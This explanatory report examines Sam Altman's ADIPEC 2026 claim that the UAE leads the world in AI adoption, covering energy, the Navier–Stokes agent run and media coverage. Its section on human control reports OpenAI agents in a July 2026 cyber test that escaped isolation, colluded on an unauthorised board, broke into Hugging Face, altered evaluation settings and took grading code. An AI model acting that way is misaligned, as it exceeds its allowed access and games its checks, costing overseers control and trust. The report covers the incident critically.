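# Sam Altman's claim at ADIPEC 2026 that the UAE leads the world in AI adoption

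## The conference, the speaker and the Emirati institutions involved

ADIPEC, the Abu Dhabi International Petroleum Exhibition and Conference, is a four-day energy trade fair held each autumn in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, spoke at the 2026 opening ceremony on 2 November. He told the audience that the UAE had "consistently been the most forward-looking country in the world for AI adoption", according to IT Business Net's *What Abu Dhabi Heard When Sam Altman Said One Word About Energy* (2026). AI adoption means the use of AI by people, companies or governments, as distinct from building AI or planning to use it. Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) reports that Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi the same day.

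### The trade fair

ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, hosts ADIPEC, and dmg events, an exhibitions company owned by Britain's Daily Mail and General Trust, organises it. The UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is its patron. *سلطان الجابر* (2026), an Arabic report from the state news agency WAM, counts the 2026 event as the 42nd.

ADIPEC 2026 was a very large conference. *ADIPEC 2026 opens in Abu Dhabi* (Waters, 2026) reports that a record 2,260 companies exhibited across all 16 halls of the Abu Dhabi National Exhibition Centre from 2 to 5 November, and that more than 40 ministers came. The organisers expected over 239,000 people from more than 170 countries. *Global energy giants gather in Abu Dhabi* (The National, 2026) gave the same two figures the day before the opening, and *Abu Dhabi Int'l Petroleum Exhibition and Conference opens* (Xinhua, 2026) put the number of companies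 at more than 2,200. The exhibitor count looks reliable, but the attendance figure is a forecast from organisers who were promoting the event.

When the fair closed, the organisers claimed more than 50,000 deals worth an estimated $67 billion, 26.4% more than in 2025 (Waters, 2026, *Record-breaking ADIPEC sees conclusion of deals worth US$67bn*). The average deal was worth about $1.3 million. People go to ADIPEC to buy and sell, so it is normal for a visiting chief executive to sign contracts there.

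AI had already featured at ADIPEC before 2026. The Circuit's *Global energy leaders call for more AI investment at ADIPEC* describes an earlier edition at which Microsoft and other technology companies shared the stage with the heads of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and TotalEnergies. Before it opened, the Emirati energy companies ADNOC, Masdar and XRG had gathered 100 leaders from technology, investment and government to discuss energy and AI.

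### Altman, his hosts and his interviewer

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and has run it since 2019. He became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Large AI models need a lot of electricity and capital, and the Gulf states have both. IT Business Net therefore presents Altman as the buyer at ADIPEC, because his costs depend on energy and he was speaking in the capital of an oil producer. But OpenAI was also selling its products to Abu Dhabi, and an Abu Dhabi investment company had already invested in OpenAI.

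The keynote speaker, Sultan Al Jaber, is both the UAE's minister of industry and advanced technology and the managing director and group chief executive of ADNOC, posts that most countries would give to different people. He also presided over the COP28 climate summit in Dubai in 2023, where critics objected to a similar combination of roles. IT Business Net points out that at ADIPEC he was opening an event hosted by ADNOC and announcing a deal it had signed.

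Altman gave a speech at the ceremony and was interviewed by Mina Al-Oraibi, editor-in-chief of The National, an English-language daily based in Abu Dhabi. The paper published an account of the interview, *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (Gnana, 2026). The National belongs to International Media Investments, a company controlled by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice-president and a brother of the president.

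Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and the president's eldest son, chairs the Executive Council, which runs the emirate's government. WAM's *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) reports that he received Altman and watched the signing, and that the meeting covered how far Abu Dhabi had brought AI into its public services. Praise of the UAE in such a friendly setting could be accurate, but it needs independent support.

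### The emirate, the federation and the state's companies

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruling family and government. Under the constitution, each emirate owns the oil and gas in its territory, and Abu Dhabi has nearly all of the oil. Abu Dhabi's ruler has always been president of the federation. The federal government runs foreign policy, defence and the national ministries, while each emirate's government handles matters such as local permits and its own investments. The government of Dubai, the best-known emirate abroad, has its own AI programmes.

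The distinction between the UAE and Abu Dhabi matters here because Altman's claim was about the country, but he signed with one emirate. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026) notes that Abu Dhabi announced the four agreements. An AI system that issues building permits in Abu Dhabi is weaker evidence about Sharjah or Fujairah, two of the smaller emirates, than about Abu Dhabi itself.

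Five Abu Dhabi institutions recur in the story, and they are closely connected:

- ADNOC is the emirate's state oil company. It belongs to Abu Dhabi, although the man who runs it also sits in the federal cabinet.
- Mubadala is one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. The emirate's government owns it outright, and it invests the emirate's money at home and abroad.
- G42 is a technology group and OpenAI's main partner in the UAE. Formally it is a private company. Mubadala is a shareholder, and so is Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. The chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, another brother of the president and the UAE's national security adviser.
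- Inception42 is a subsidiary of G42. It signed several of the November agreements with OpenAI.
- MGX is an investment company for AI. Abu Dhabi set it up in 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it too. OpenAI is one of its investments.

So there is little separation between government, ruling family and company. When a large company in the United States or Germany takes up AI, it has usually made a commercial decision, which a researcher can treat as evidence separate from government policy. That is harder with ADNOC or Mubadala, because the government owns them. This control lends Altman's claim some support, because the state can push a new technology through its biggest companies quickly. But it also weakens the evidence, because an impressive run of announcements can come from what amounts to one decision-maker.

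MGX adds a further complication. Through it, Abu Dhabi gains when OpenAI grows more valuable, and OpenAI gains when Abu Dhabi buys its products.

### The week of the fair

ADIPEC 2026 took place during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February. Altman spoke on day 248, by the count in Russo's *Iran War Day 248* (2026). Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Roughly a fifth of the world's oil supply passed through it in peacetime, according to EconoTimes' *Oil Rises After U.S. Strike Reports as Iran Peace Hopes Persist* (2026). Al Jaber told the opening ceremony that the disruption had drained nearly a billion barrels from the world's inventories and that logistics had risen from less than 5% of the cost of a barrel to more than 30%.

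In March, a third Iranian attack in four days at least partly halted oil loading at the Emirati port of Fujairah, The Express Tribune reported in *Oil giant bosses skip US energy conference*. The port lies outside the strait, and a pipeline connects it to Abu Dhabi's oilfields, so the emirate can export oil from there if the strait is blockaded.

By November there was some hope of a settlement. Qatar was mediating talks in Doha on reopening the strait, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell 7.63% to $104.77 a barrel on the fair's opening day. But the fighting continued. Two tankers were attacked the day before the fair opened, and American strikes were reported around Qeshm, an Iranian island in the strait, after the first day. *Indian sailor killed after vessel attacked off Oman* (Vasundharadevi, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026) covered those strikes and a death at sea in the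 same week.

Conferences in the region had been disrupted for months. In October the organisers of a world energy congress in Riyadh dropped the chief executives of ExxonMobil, TotalEnergies, Shell, Chevron and BP from the programme after deadly attacks on the city. El Safty and Choukeir (2026) report in *Top oil executives dropped from event schedule after Riyadh attacks* that Yemen's Houthis, allies of Iran, had claimed the attacks. The research firm Gartner called off a meeting for IT executives in Dubai that month because of uncertainty over travel.

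ADIPEC went ahead with some absences. On 29 October the Israeli site ynet carried a news flash, Reuters' *דיווח* (2026), that the American energy companies ExxonMobil and Chevron had cancelled their executives' trips to the Emirates over security fears. Neither company withdrew from the fair altogether. Waters lists both among the participants, and a Xinhua photographer found ExxonMobil's booth there on opening day.

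Altman attended the conference, but the heads of two of the largest American oil companies did not. Al Jaber's keynote dwelt on the UAE's resilience. According to WAM's Arabic account, he said that talent and capital had stayed through the crisis and that the economy had kept growing. A government trying to convey that message had more reason than usual to welcome the head of OpenAI and publicise any praise from him. None of this shows that the war influenced Altman's choice of words.

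### Four things the claim could mean

"Forward-looking on AI adoption" could describe at least four things, and a country could lead on one of them while trailing on another.

One is *breadth of use*, meaning how many people use AI. To compare countries, it has to be measured as a share of the population or of working-age adults, since the UAE has only around 11 million residents and could never have the most users. Breadth is the easiest of the four to count and rank, but it is crude, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

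*Depth of use* is how much of an organisation's work, such as that of a ministry, a bank or an oil company, runs through AI. Good evidence would be the number of tasks that AI systems complete, the volume of text they process, the hours they save, or the decisions that staff no longer make by hand. A signed agreement does not yet show depth of use. ADNOC announced at ADIPEC that it would deploy OpenAI Frontier, a platform for coordinating AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction), but the deployment was still only planned on 2 November.

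The UAE also made an *early commitment* to AI. It appointed a minister of state for artificial intelligence in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT existed, and few governments have done anything comparable. Altman seems to have had this kind of commitment in mind, since he went on to say that the country had "decided to go all in on AI", going back to ChatGPT's launch. Such decisions are on the public record and easy to check, but a government can appoint a minister without many of its citizens or civil servants changing how they work.

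The last is *ambition*, or how much the government plans to do and how soon. This is the closest to the ordinary meaning of "forward-looking". It is the hardest to compare across countries, because plans use different units and deadlines, and the easiest to show, because announcing a target takes little effort. Ambition becomes evidence of adoption only when someone checks what the government delivered.

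Altman's wording does not settle which of these he meant. "Adoption" suggests breadth and depth, while "forward-looking" suggests commitment and ambition, so a listener could accept the claim on one reading and reject it on another. Two other phrases make the claim stricter than it sounds. "In the world" requires a comparison with every other serious candidate, and "consistently" requires the lead to have lasted, so ranking first in a single year would not be enough.

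The Arabic translation of the phrase is looser still. WAM's *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ"أوبن إيه آي": الإمارات أكثر دول العالم تطلعاً للمستقبل* (2026), carried by the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, reports that Altman called the UAE the most forward-looking country "in the field of artificial intelligence", and does not mention adoption in its headline or opening sentence. That wording would also cover areas other than adoption in which the UAE has spent heavily, such as data centres, home-grown AI models and investments abroad.

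## What Altman said on 2 November 2026

### The wording of the claim

Altman said he thought the UAE had consistently been "the most forward-looking country in the world for AI adoption". His reason was that, going back to the launch of ChatGPT, "this is a country that has decided ...".

The full English quotation comes from a commentary that ACN Newswire, a press release distributor, sent out from Hong Kong on 5 November and IT Business Net carried. The commentary credits some of Altman's remarks on energy to a trade publication, Energy Connects, but its only source for the praise is "ADIPEC opening", which is thin sourcing. However, the headline of Emirates 24|7's *UAE world's most forward-looking country for AI adoption* (2026), a WAM report published on the evening of the speech, has the same superlative and the same reference to adoption. ADIPEC also put the session on YouTube, and Gnana's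 article in The National carries a still from the video, so readers can check the quotation against the recording. The fullest account of the session is in Arabic, in a Dubai newspaper. Al Bayan's *سام ألتمان من أبوظبي* (2026) reports that he placed the UAE among the most forward-looking countries, which is a weaker claim.

Altman presented the claim as his opinion, opening with "I think." He based it on a decision the UAE had made and cited no figure or ranking. He also said when the country made that decision. Measured from ChatGPT's launch, "consistently" covers about four years, which excludes the appointment of an AI minister in 2017.

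In those two sentences, Altman spoke of "a country" as if it had made a single choice, and mentioned neither government nor business. WAM's report of his meeting with the Crown Prince was more specific, referring to AI in "government services and key economic sectors", but that phrase was about Abu Dhabi. In Al Bayan's account, Altman came closest to mentioning either when he said, after the compliment, that partnership with Emirati institutions made it possible to build large applications that combine advanced technology, infrastructure and specialist knowledge. It is reasonable to test his claim against what ministries and companies do with AI, but that test relies on an interpretation of what he said.

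A written statement in Altman's name from the same day says that Abu Dhabi and the UAE are setting a "global standard". People sometimes confuse this with his stage remark, but the claims differ because a country can set a standard for others without using AI more than they do. Companies tend to agree the text of such statements with their partners, so the stage remark is probably the better guide to what Altman himself thinks.

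Altman's praise of the UAE was a small part of the session. *HE Dr Sultan Al Jaber and Sam Altman highlight energy, AI* (2026), a summary of the opening by the organiser, dmg events, has energy, AI and investment in its headline but not the praise.

### Colleagues, discovery and a "new renaissance"

Altman said tools such as ChatGPT help people do their jobs more efficiently. According to WAM, he added that some had begun to treat AI as a colleague or a member of the team. This differs from using a chatbot that answers one question at a time, because one person can give agents several tasks in the morning and spend the afternoon checking the results. An organisation that works this way uses AI far more deeply than one whose staff occasionally ask for help with an email. But Altman was describing a general trend, and in Al Bayan's account he did not connect it to Emirati workplaces in particular.

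He was more excited about science. He said AI was becoming "a platform for scientific discovery" and had begun, in the past few months, to solve mathematical problems that people could not. He expected it to do the same in other sciences and on the hard problems of producing energy.

But mathematics is an unusually favourable place to start, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), a New York Times report, explains. Companies now improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a problem many times and gets a signal when it does something right. This works well when it is certain which answers are right, and in mathematics a computer can often check them. A new turbine blade is harder to check. Simulation helps, but somebody still has to make the blade and run it, and a new material has to survive years of heat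 and corrosion. So AI may well move from proofs to power stations, but probably more slowly than its progress in mathematics suggests.

Altman told the audience that advanced models could now, for the first time, make a tangible difference to how abundant energy is and how efficiently companies produce it. He gave new materials, better turbine designs and higher output as examples, and said this was one reason he was enthusiastic about working with ADNOC. He also said that models had gained this ability only in the past few months. That fits awkwardly with the word "consistently" in his claim about the UAE. If the most valuable uses of AI in energy are only a few months old, no country has had time to build a long record of adopting them, and the UAE's record since 2022 must rest on earlier and simpler uses.

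Altman used the phrase "new renaissance" when discussing how to describe the whole change. He said that calling AI a new industrial revolution was accurate but left out much of what was now becoming possible. He pictured one person talking through a wide range of ideas and problems with an intelligent system, and coming away with solutions or products that would have been out of reach before. The phrase emphasises what an individual can do, whereas "industrial revolution" suggests factories and output. *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) reports that he used it again about a month later at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud-computing business.

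### The 10,000 agents

Altman gave the example of an experiment in which 10,000 AI agents worked together for four days with no hierarchy or central management. According to Al Bayan, he said the agents explored different paths, shared what they found, learned from one another and decided for themselves what to work on.

This was almost certainly the run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. EconoTimes, citing The National, reports that Altman told the audience OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and the details match. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also reports 10,000 agents, and OpenAI put the time at 88 hours, or three days and sixteen hours. If every agent ran throughout, that comes to 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years for a single agent.

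The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its density set to 1, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and ν is the viscosity, a measure of how thick the fluid is. The term (u·∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion into smaller and faster swirls, while ν∇²u describes internal friction, which smooths the swirls out. Mathematicians proved decades ago that a two-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. Nobody knew whether the same was true in three dimensions, or whether the flow could reach a point where the equations break down.

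The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, named the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each solution. Only one of the seven had been solved before September 2026. OpenAI's system proved that the breakdown can happen, answering a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that the dynamics "can develop a singularity in finite time". Nobody expects real water to behave this way, because the equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous and real fluids consist of molecules.

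OpenAI published the proof on 8 September, together with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to EconoTimes, the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its evaluation for the prize would take time. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

Altman's description of the run as having no hierarchy leaves out the people involved. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The Straits Times reports that the company deployed them in teams and that its researchers passed key ideas from one team to another. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", said Dan Roberts, one of those researchers. People also chose the problem. OpenAI acknowledged that it had turned its resources to Navier–Stokes after hearing that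 other mathematicians were exploring similar research, though it said it had seen none of their work. The night before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had posted that he was working along similar lines with a colleague at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. "No central management" is therefore a fair description of how the agents behaved among themselves, but not of the project as a whole.

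Altman's story suited an energy fair because ADNOC had just agreed to use OpenAI's platform for coordinating agents, and the story was about thousands of agents doing something no person had managed. But the example doesn't transfer directly to the oil business. OpenAI used a model it had not released, on a problem where a computer could confirm the answer. An oil company deciding where to drill has no tool like Lean to check the agents' answer before it spends the money.

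### Why he said energy was the limit

Asked to name the one challenge he faced, Altman answered with a single word: "Energy." His argument for this has three steps.

He began with efficiency, saying that the energy needed for each query is falling as models and hardware improve. Al Bayan reports him saying that it had dropped considerably, but gives no figure.

The second step is that cheaper use leads to more use. Economists call this a rebound effect. When it is strong enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small units of text, often parts of words. Total energy use is the number of tokens processed multiplied by the energy each one takes. Suppose that the price of a token falls in line with its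 energy. If halving the price doubles the number of tokens people want, total energy use stays the same, and if it triples the number, total energy use rises by half. Altman's argument depends on demand more than doubling when the price halves, and the growth of AI use so far makes that plausible. But people also use more AI because it can do more, and they would have wanted some of that extra use even at the old prices.

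Altman called energy "the very dominant factor" in what AI will cost and how much of it there can be. He expected most of the other costs to keep falling as OpenAI built more efficient models and robots made chip factories more productive and assembled server racks in data centres. Energy was the exception because "atoms are still atoms" and somebody has to build the power supply.

This could happen even if energy is a modest expense today. In a made-up example, energy accounts for $10 of every $100 spent on running AI. If all the other costs fall by 90%, from $90 to $9, and energy stays at $10, energy becomes more than half of the bill. This assumes that energy costs will fall more slowly than the rest, which is a forecast, and Altman himself hopes that AI will help bring energy costs down.

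To show how quickly use has grown, he said that the heaviest user inside OpenAI used about 100,000 tokens a month six years ago and that today's heaviest user uses about 500 billion. A token is usually about three-quarters of an English word, so the first figure is equivalent to one shortish novel a month. The second averages around 190,000 tokens a second. Nobody types or reads that fast, so today's heaviest user must be running a great many agents or automated programs.

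The increase is five-million-fold. For the heaviest user's energy consumption to have stayed level, the energy per token would have had to fall to one five-millionth of what it was, a cut of 99.99998%. Spread over six years, that means a thirteen-fold improvement every year, or a halving about every three months. Anything less leaves a large increase:

| Energy per token falls by a factor of | Heaviest user's energy use rises by a factor of |
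|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 500 |
| 5,000,000 | 1 (no change) |

So the example illustrates Altman's point about efficiency well, because no plausible improvement could have kept up. But it is almost useless as a guide to AI's total demand for energy. It compares two extreme individuals, and extreme use can grow much faster than average use. The starting point was also very low, since in late 2020 OpenAI had only recently begun to offer GPT-3 to outside developers and ChatGPT was two years away. Tokens also differ in how much energy they take. An agent often rereads the same material many times during a job, and a system that stores its earlier work can process that repeated text with much less energy than it needs to write something new.

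Altman spoke of energy per query, but a query has no fixed size. In 2022 it was typically a question with an answer of a few hundred words. Now it can be an instruction that an agent works on for hours. So energy per token can fall steeply while energy per query rises.

Total electricity use by data centres is growing far less than five-million-fold. According to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures from April 2026, quoted by IT Business Net, the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of global demand. These totals include computing other than AI, and they roughly double in five years, which is growth of about 14% a year. That is fast for an electricity forecast, and a doubling can put heavy strain on a particular grid.

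### Could AI add to the world's energy?

Altman also said that the AI industry had spent years telling the energy industry what it needed, and that it was time to help in return. According to Al Bayan, the goal was to increase the world's energy supply by more than the growing data centres would consume.

That is a demanding test, but the IEA's figures offer some support for the idea that AI could meet it. The agency estimates, in a figure IT Business Net also quotes, that existing AI tools could cut the world's final energy consumption by about 3% by 2035, for example by monitoring grids and equipment. That would save more than 13 exajoules, or about 3,600 terawatt-hours, which is nearly four times what the agency expects data centres to use in 2030.

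The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should. The two figures are for different years, and data centres will presumably keep growing between 2030 and 2035. The saving covers all kinds of energy, including fuel burned in engines and furnaces, but data centres need electricity, and a gas-fired power station burns roughly two units of energy in gas to produce one of electricity. The saving also depends on companies and grid operators worldwide installing these applications and using them well. And by Altman's own reasoning, cheaper energy would encourage people to use more of it.

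The IEA's estimate also differs from what Altman described. It covers energy saved by monitoring equipment, which reduces demand, while he was talking about new supply from materials and machines that AI helps to invent. No one can yet reliably estimate how large that supply would be. The ADNOC partnership may give an early indication, but an imperfect one, because extra oil from a better-managed field adds to the world's energy supply without providing electricity to a data centre. IT Business Net points out that Altman marked this part of his speech as speculation.

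### Human control and the Hugging Face break-in

Altman was firmest about human control over AI, which he told Mina Al-Oraibi was a principle with "no room for debate". Gnana's article took its headline from the phrase. Altman said that companies must build AI to serve people, and that it should remain a tool and not replace people or take over the authority to make decisions. Al Jaber made much the same point in his own speech: "Systems don't carry responsibility, people do."

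According to Al Bayan, Altman also accepted that as AI systems grow more capable, the companies building them must show that they can prevent serious accidents and keep the systems' behaviour in line with human values and goals (what researchers call alignment). He said the companies must also offer safeguards that give the public reason for confidence.

Altman made similar statements elsewhere that autumn. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) reports that in September he told the United Nations Security Council that developers should put off training an AI model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of it. Within two days of the Abu Dhabi session, Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) quoted his post on X that the need for human control "should ultimately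 constrain AI progress". That goes further than his reported remarks at ADIPEC, because it implies that a company should sometimes slow down. He had already agreed in September with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the need to "pace the frontier", and he had backed giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models anyway.

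OpenAI's own record that summer shows why the public might want proof. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

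The agents reached OpenAI's computers as well as another company's. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on the work of others on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's research machines. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

The break-in and the Navier–Stokes run took place less than two months apart. In both, large numbers of agents pooled what they had learned and chose their own next steps without a central manager. OpenAI wanted the agents working on the proof to do this, but had tried to prevent it in the security test. A customer thinking of using agents on oilfields or permit applications would want to know how OpenAI tells the two situations apart, and how quickly its staff can stop the agents if OpenAI misjudges. Al Bayan's account of the ADIPEC session describes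 Altman celebrating the 10,000 agents and does not mention Hugging Face.

OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". It has also committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, The Straits Times reported. On 16 November, two weeks after Altman spoke in Abu Dhabi, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

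## How the remarks were reported

Altman's praise of the UAE took up two sentences of a long session, and news outlets gave it very different amounts of attention. WAM made it a headline, while Al Bayan put it in the second-to-last paragraph of an article about something else. Stanciuc's report on the four agreements, published by the technology site The Next Web, quoted a written statement from Altman but left out the stage remark.

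Most people who came across the claim probably read it in a headline or a translation rather than watching the recording. Some of those versions are easier to defend than what Altman said, and others are harder.

### The main reports

EconoTimes published a digest of articles by The National, Reuters and Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency. According to EconoTimes, Anadolu reported Altman's view that human judgement, creativity and accountability should stay central to how people use AI. Reuters's own report circulated as a reprint.

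| Report | Owner or publisher | Subject of the headline | The claim | Other context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM, in Arabic | UAE federal government | Praise of the UAE | "Most forward-looking" in the field of AI | ADNOC and G42 partnership, work, science, energy |
| WAM, in English | UAE federal government | Praise of the UAE | "Most forward-looking" for AI adoption | ADNOC and G42 partnership |
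| Al Bayan | Government of Dubai | A "new renaissance" | "Among the most" forward-looking in adopting AI | Science, energy, human control, the agreements |
| Gnana, in The National | Sheikh Mansour's media company | Human control of AI | Not in the headline or summary line | Energy as the industry's biggest challenge |
| WAM, in Gulf News | Al Nisr Publishing, a private company | The Crown Prince's meeting with Altman | Absent; has the written statement | Details of the four agreements |
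| dmg events | Daily Mail and General Trust | Energy, AI and investment | Not in the headline | Al Jaber's call to rethink the energy industry |
| Reuters | Thomson Reuters | ADNOC's deal with OpenAI | Absent | OpenAI's fundraising, security fears |
| EconoTimes | Private news site | Human control and the UAE deals | Absent | Energy, the Millennium Prize problem |
| Stanciuc, in The Next Web | Tekpon, a software marketplace | The four agreements | Absent; has the written statement | How the permits pilot works |
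| IT Business Net | Commentary sent out by ACN Newswire | Altman's one-word answer, "Energy" | Full quotation | What each speaker had to sell |

The praise appears in three separate accounts, from WAM, Al Bayan and the ACN commentary. Emarat Al Youm credits its article to WAM, which also supplied the English report in Emirates 24|7. Al Ittihad names its own news centre as the author, but its headline and opening are the same as WAM's. These three outlets therefore add nothing to WAM's evidence about what Altman said.

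Those accounts also differ in how they explain the praise. The commentary includes Altman's reason, that the country had gone "all in" after ChatGPT's launch. Al Bayan follows the praise with his remark about large projects with Emirati institutions. WAM's Arabic report opens with the praise and moves straight to the partnership with ADNOC and G42, without giving Altman's reason.

### How the wording changed

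Only the ACN commentary includes all four parts of Altman's English sentence that affect how strong his claim is: "I think", "consistently", "the most" and "for AI adoption".

| Version | "I think" | "Consistently" | Rank | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACN commentary | Yes | Yes | The most | AI adoption |
| WAM's English headline | No | No | The most | AI adoption |
| WAM's Arabic report | No | No | The most | AI in general |
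| Al Bayan | No | No | Among the most | AI adoption |

Leaving out "I think" does little harm, because readers can still tell that the claim is one man's opinion. WAM's headlines in both languages attribute it to OpenAI's chief executive, and both Arabic reports use a verb meaning "described".

Omitting "consistently" matters more, because someone could check the shorter version against a single recent ranking and conclude that Altman was right without testing his full claim.

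WAM's Arabic version also leaves out that Altman's claim was only about adoption. The UAE's rivals in adoption include small, rich countries such as Singapore, but a claim about AI as a whole compares it with the United States and China, whose companies build the leading models. A journalist translating the Arabic back into English could easily report that Altman ranked the UAE above both the United States and China, which he did not do.

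The Arabic version went to readers in the UAE and across the region, and its broader wording is at least as likely to be a translator's oversight as deliberate flattery. "In the field of AI" is a stock phrase in Arabic news writing, and a translator in a hurry could use it without noticing that it changed the meaning. On the same evening, WAM's English desk correctly limited the claim to AI adoption, which suggests that the agency had no policy of inflating it.

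Al Bayan kept the subject of the claim but weakened the UAE's rank from first to among the highest. In Arabic, *akthar duwal al-ʿālam* followed by a quality means the country that has the most of it in the world. Adding the single word *min* ("from" or "among") in front changes the meaning to one of the countries that have the most. A reporter working from notes or through a live interpreter might lose that distinction, and newspapers often soften superlatives out of habit.

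Al Bayan also chose a different word for "forward-looking". WAM used *taṭalluʿ*, which suggests looking ahead with hope. Al Bayan used *istishrāf*, or foresight, a word the UAE government has used in its planning since it launched a national foresight strategy in 2016. Readers in the Emirates would recognise it as official vocabulary. It also makes the praise slightly more about planning and less about present use of AI.

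English-language headlines had been making similar changes for months. In February the deputy prime minister, Sheikh Saif bin Zayed, said the UAE had become "the world's leading country in the AI adoption index", a Microsoft ranking based on the share of people who had used generative AI. The National reported his speech under the headline *The UAE is leading the way in the global AI race* (2026). The article explained what Microsoft had measured, but "AI race" normally means a contest to build the most powerful systems, which the index did not measure.

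Gulf News provided an even clearer example in August, when Ata, in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, reported on a World Bank study. The article has three titles:

- The title attached to shared links puts the UAE in the top 10 for ChatGPT adoption.
- The headline on the page puts it "among global leaders in artificial intelligence".
- The title in the browser tab calls it a "global AI leader".

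Only the first of these specifies what the World Bank had counted, and it is also the least flattering. It fits Al Bayan's "among the most" better than Altman's "the most", at least for ChatGPT.

When Altman spoke in November, Emirati readers had already seen officials and newspapers describe their country as a leader in AI. WAM may have chosen his praise for the headline partly because it fitted this familiar description and needed no explanation or defence.

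### What each outlet led with

Reuters and WAM both reported the morning accurately but covered different parts of it. On 2 November, Reuters reported that an Abu Dhabi oil company had signed up to use OpenAI's software, that OpenAI was raising money and that there were security worries about the fair. It did not mention Altman's claim that the UAE led the world in AI adoption, which WAM reported in its account of the session.

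Reuters and WAM have different readers. Reuters sells news to banks, traders and other media companies, which can act on a contract or a funding round but have little use for a compliment from a visiting chief executive. WAM exists partly to report on how the UAE is doing and how others see it, so for WAM the compliment was the most useful remark of the day.

Stanciuc's report in The Next Web explains in its first paragraph that OpenAI's models help Abu Dhabi's officials check permit and certificate applications against the rules, and that the pilot is already running on food imports. WAM's report on the signing covers the same project but introduces it as "the world's first AI-native Machine-Readable Government initiative". The Next Web attributes the emirate's ambition to become the first "AI-native" government to an official statement.

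The Next Web relied heavily on the Abu Dhabi Media Office, which supplied both the account of the signing and the photograph. The site quoted the first sentence of Altman's written statement, which praised the country and mentioned a "global standard". It left out the second, in which he said OpenAI was proud to support the UAE's ambition and spoke of a shared commitment to safety. A recording of the session was also available.

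Timing explains part of the difference. In Abu Dhabi time, EconoTimes published its digest at 2.44pm and The Next Web published its article at 5.46pm. Emarat Al Youm posted WAM's Arabic report of the praise at 8pm, and Emirates 24|7 posted the English one at 9.34pm. WAM may have sent its text to subscribers somewhat earlier, but a foreign journalist writing in the afternoon probably had no agency report of the praise to copy, and would have had to hear it in the session or find it in the video. Its absence from the afternoon articles is therefore weak evidence that anyone judged it unimportant or untrue.

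EconoTimes's digest mentions human control, energy and the Millennium Prize problem, all from The National's interview, but not the praise for the UAE. The National may have given the remark little space, or a one-minute article may simply have had no room for it.

The organiser, dmg events, had good reason to promote the compliment but also left it out of its headline. Its customers are energy companies that buy stands and tickets, and they are more likely to return for a discussion of energy than for praise of the host country.

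### Who owns the Emirati outlets

Most of the Emirati outlets that carried the praise are state-owned. The federal government owns WAM, Abu Dhabi's government owns Al Ittihad through Abu Dhabi Media, and Dubai's government owns Al Bayan, Emarat Al Youm and Emirates 24|7 through Dubai Media.

Ownership does not explain the differences in wording, though. Dubai Media owns both Emarat Al Youm and Al Bayan, but their reports differed on the same evening. Emarat Al Youm carried an agency report that presented the UAE as the most forward-looking country, while Al Bayan wrote its own and placed the UAE among the most forward-looking. If Dubai Media had told its papers how to present the compliment, the two would presumably have matched.

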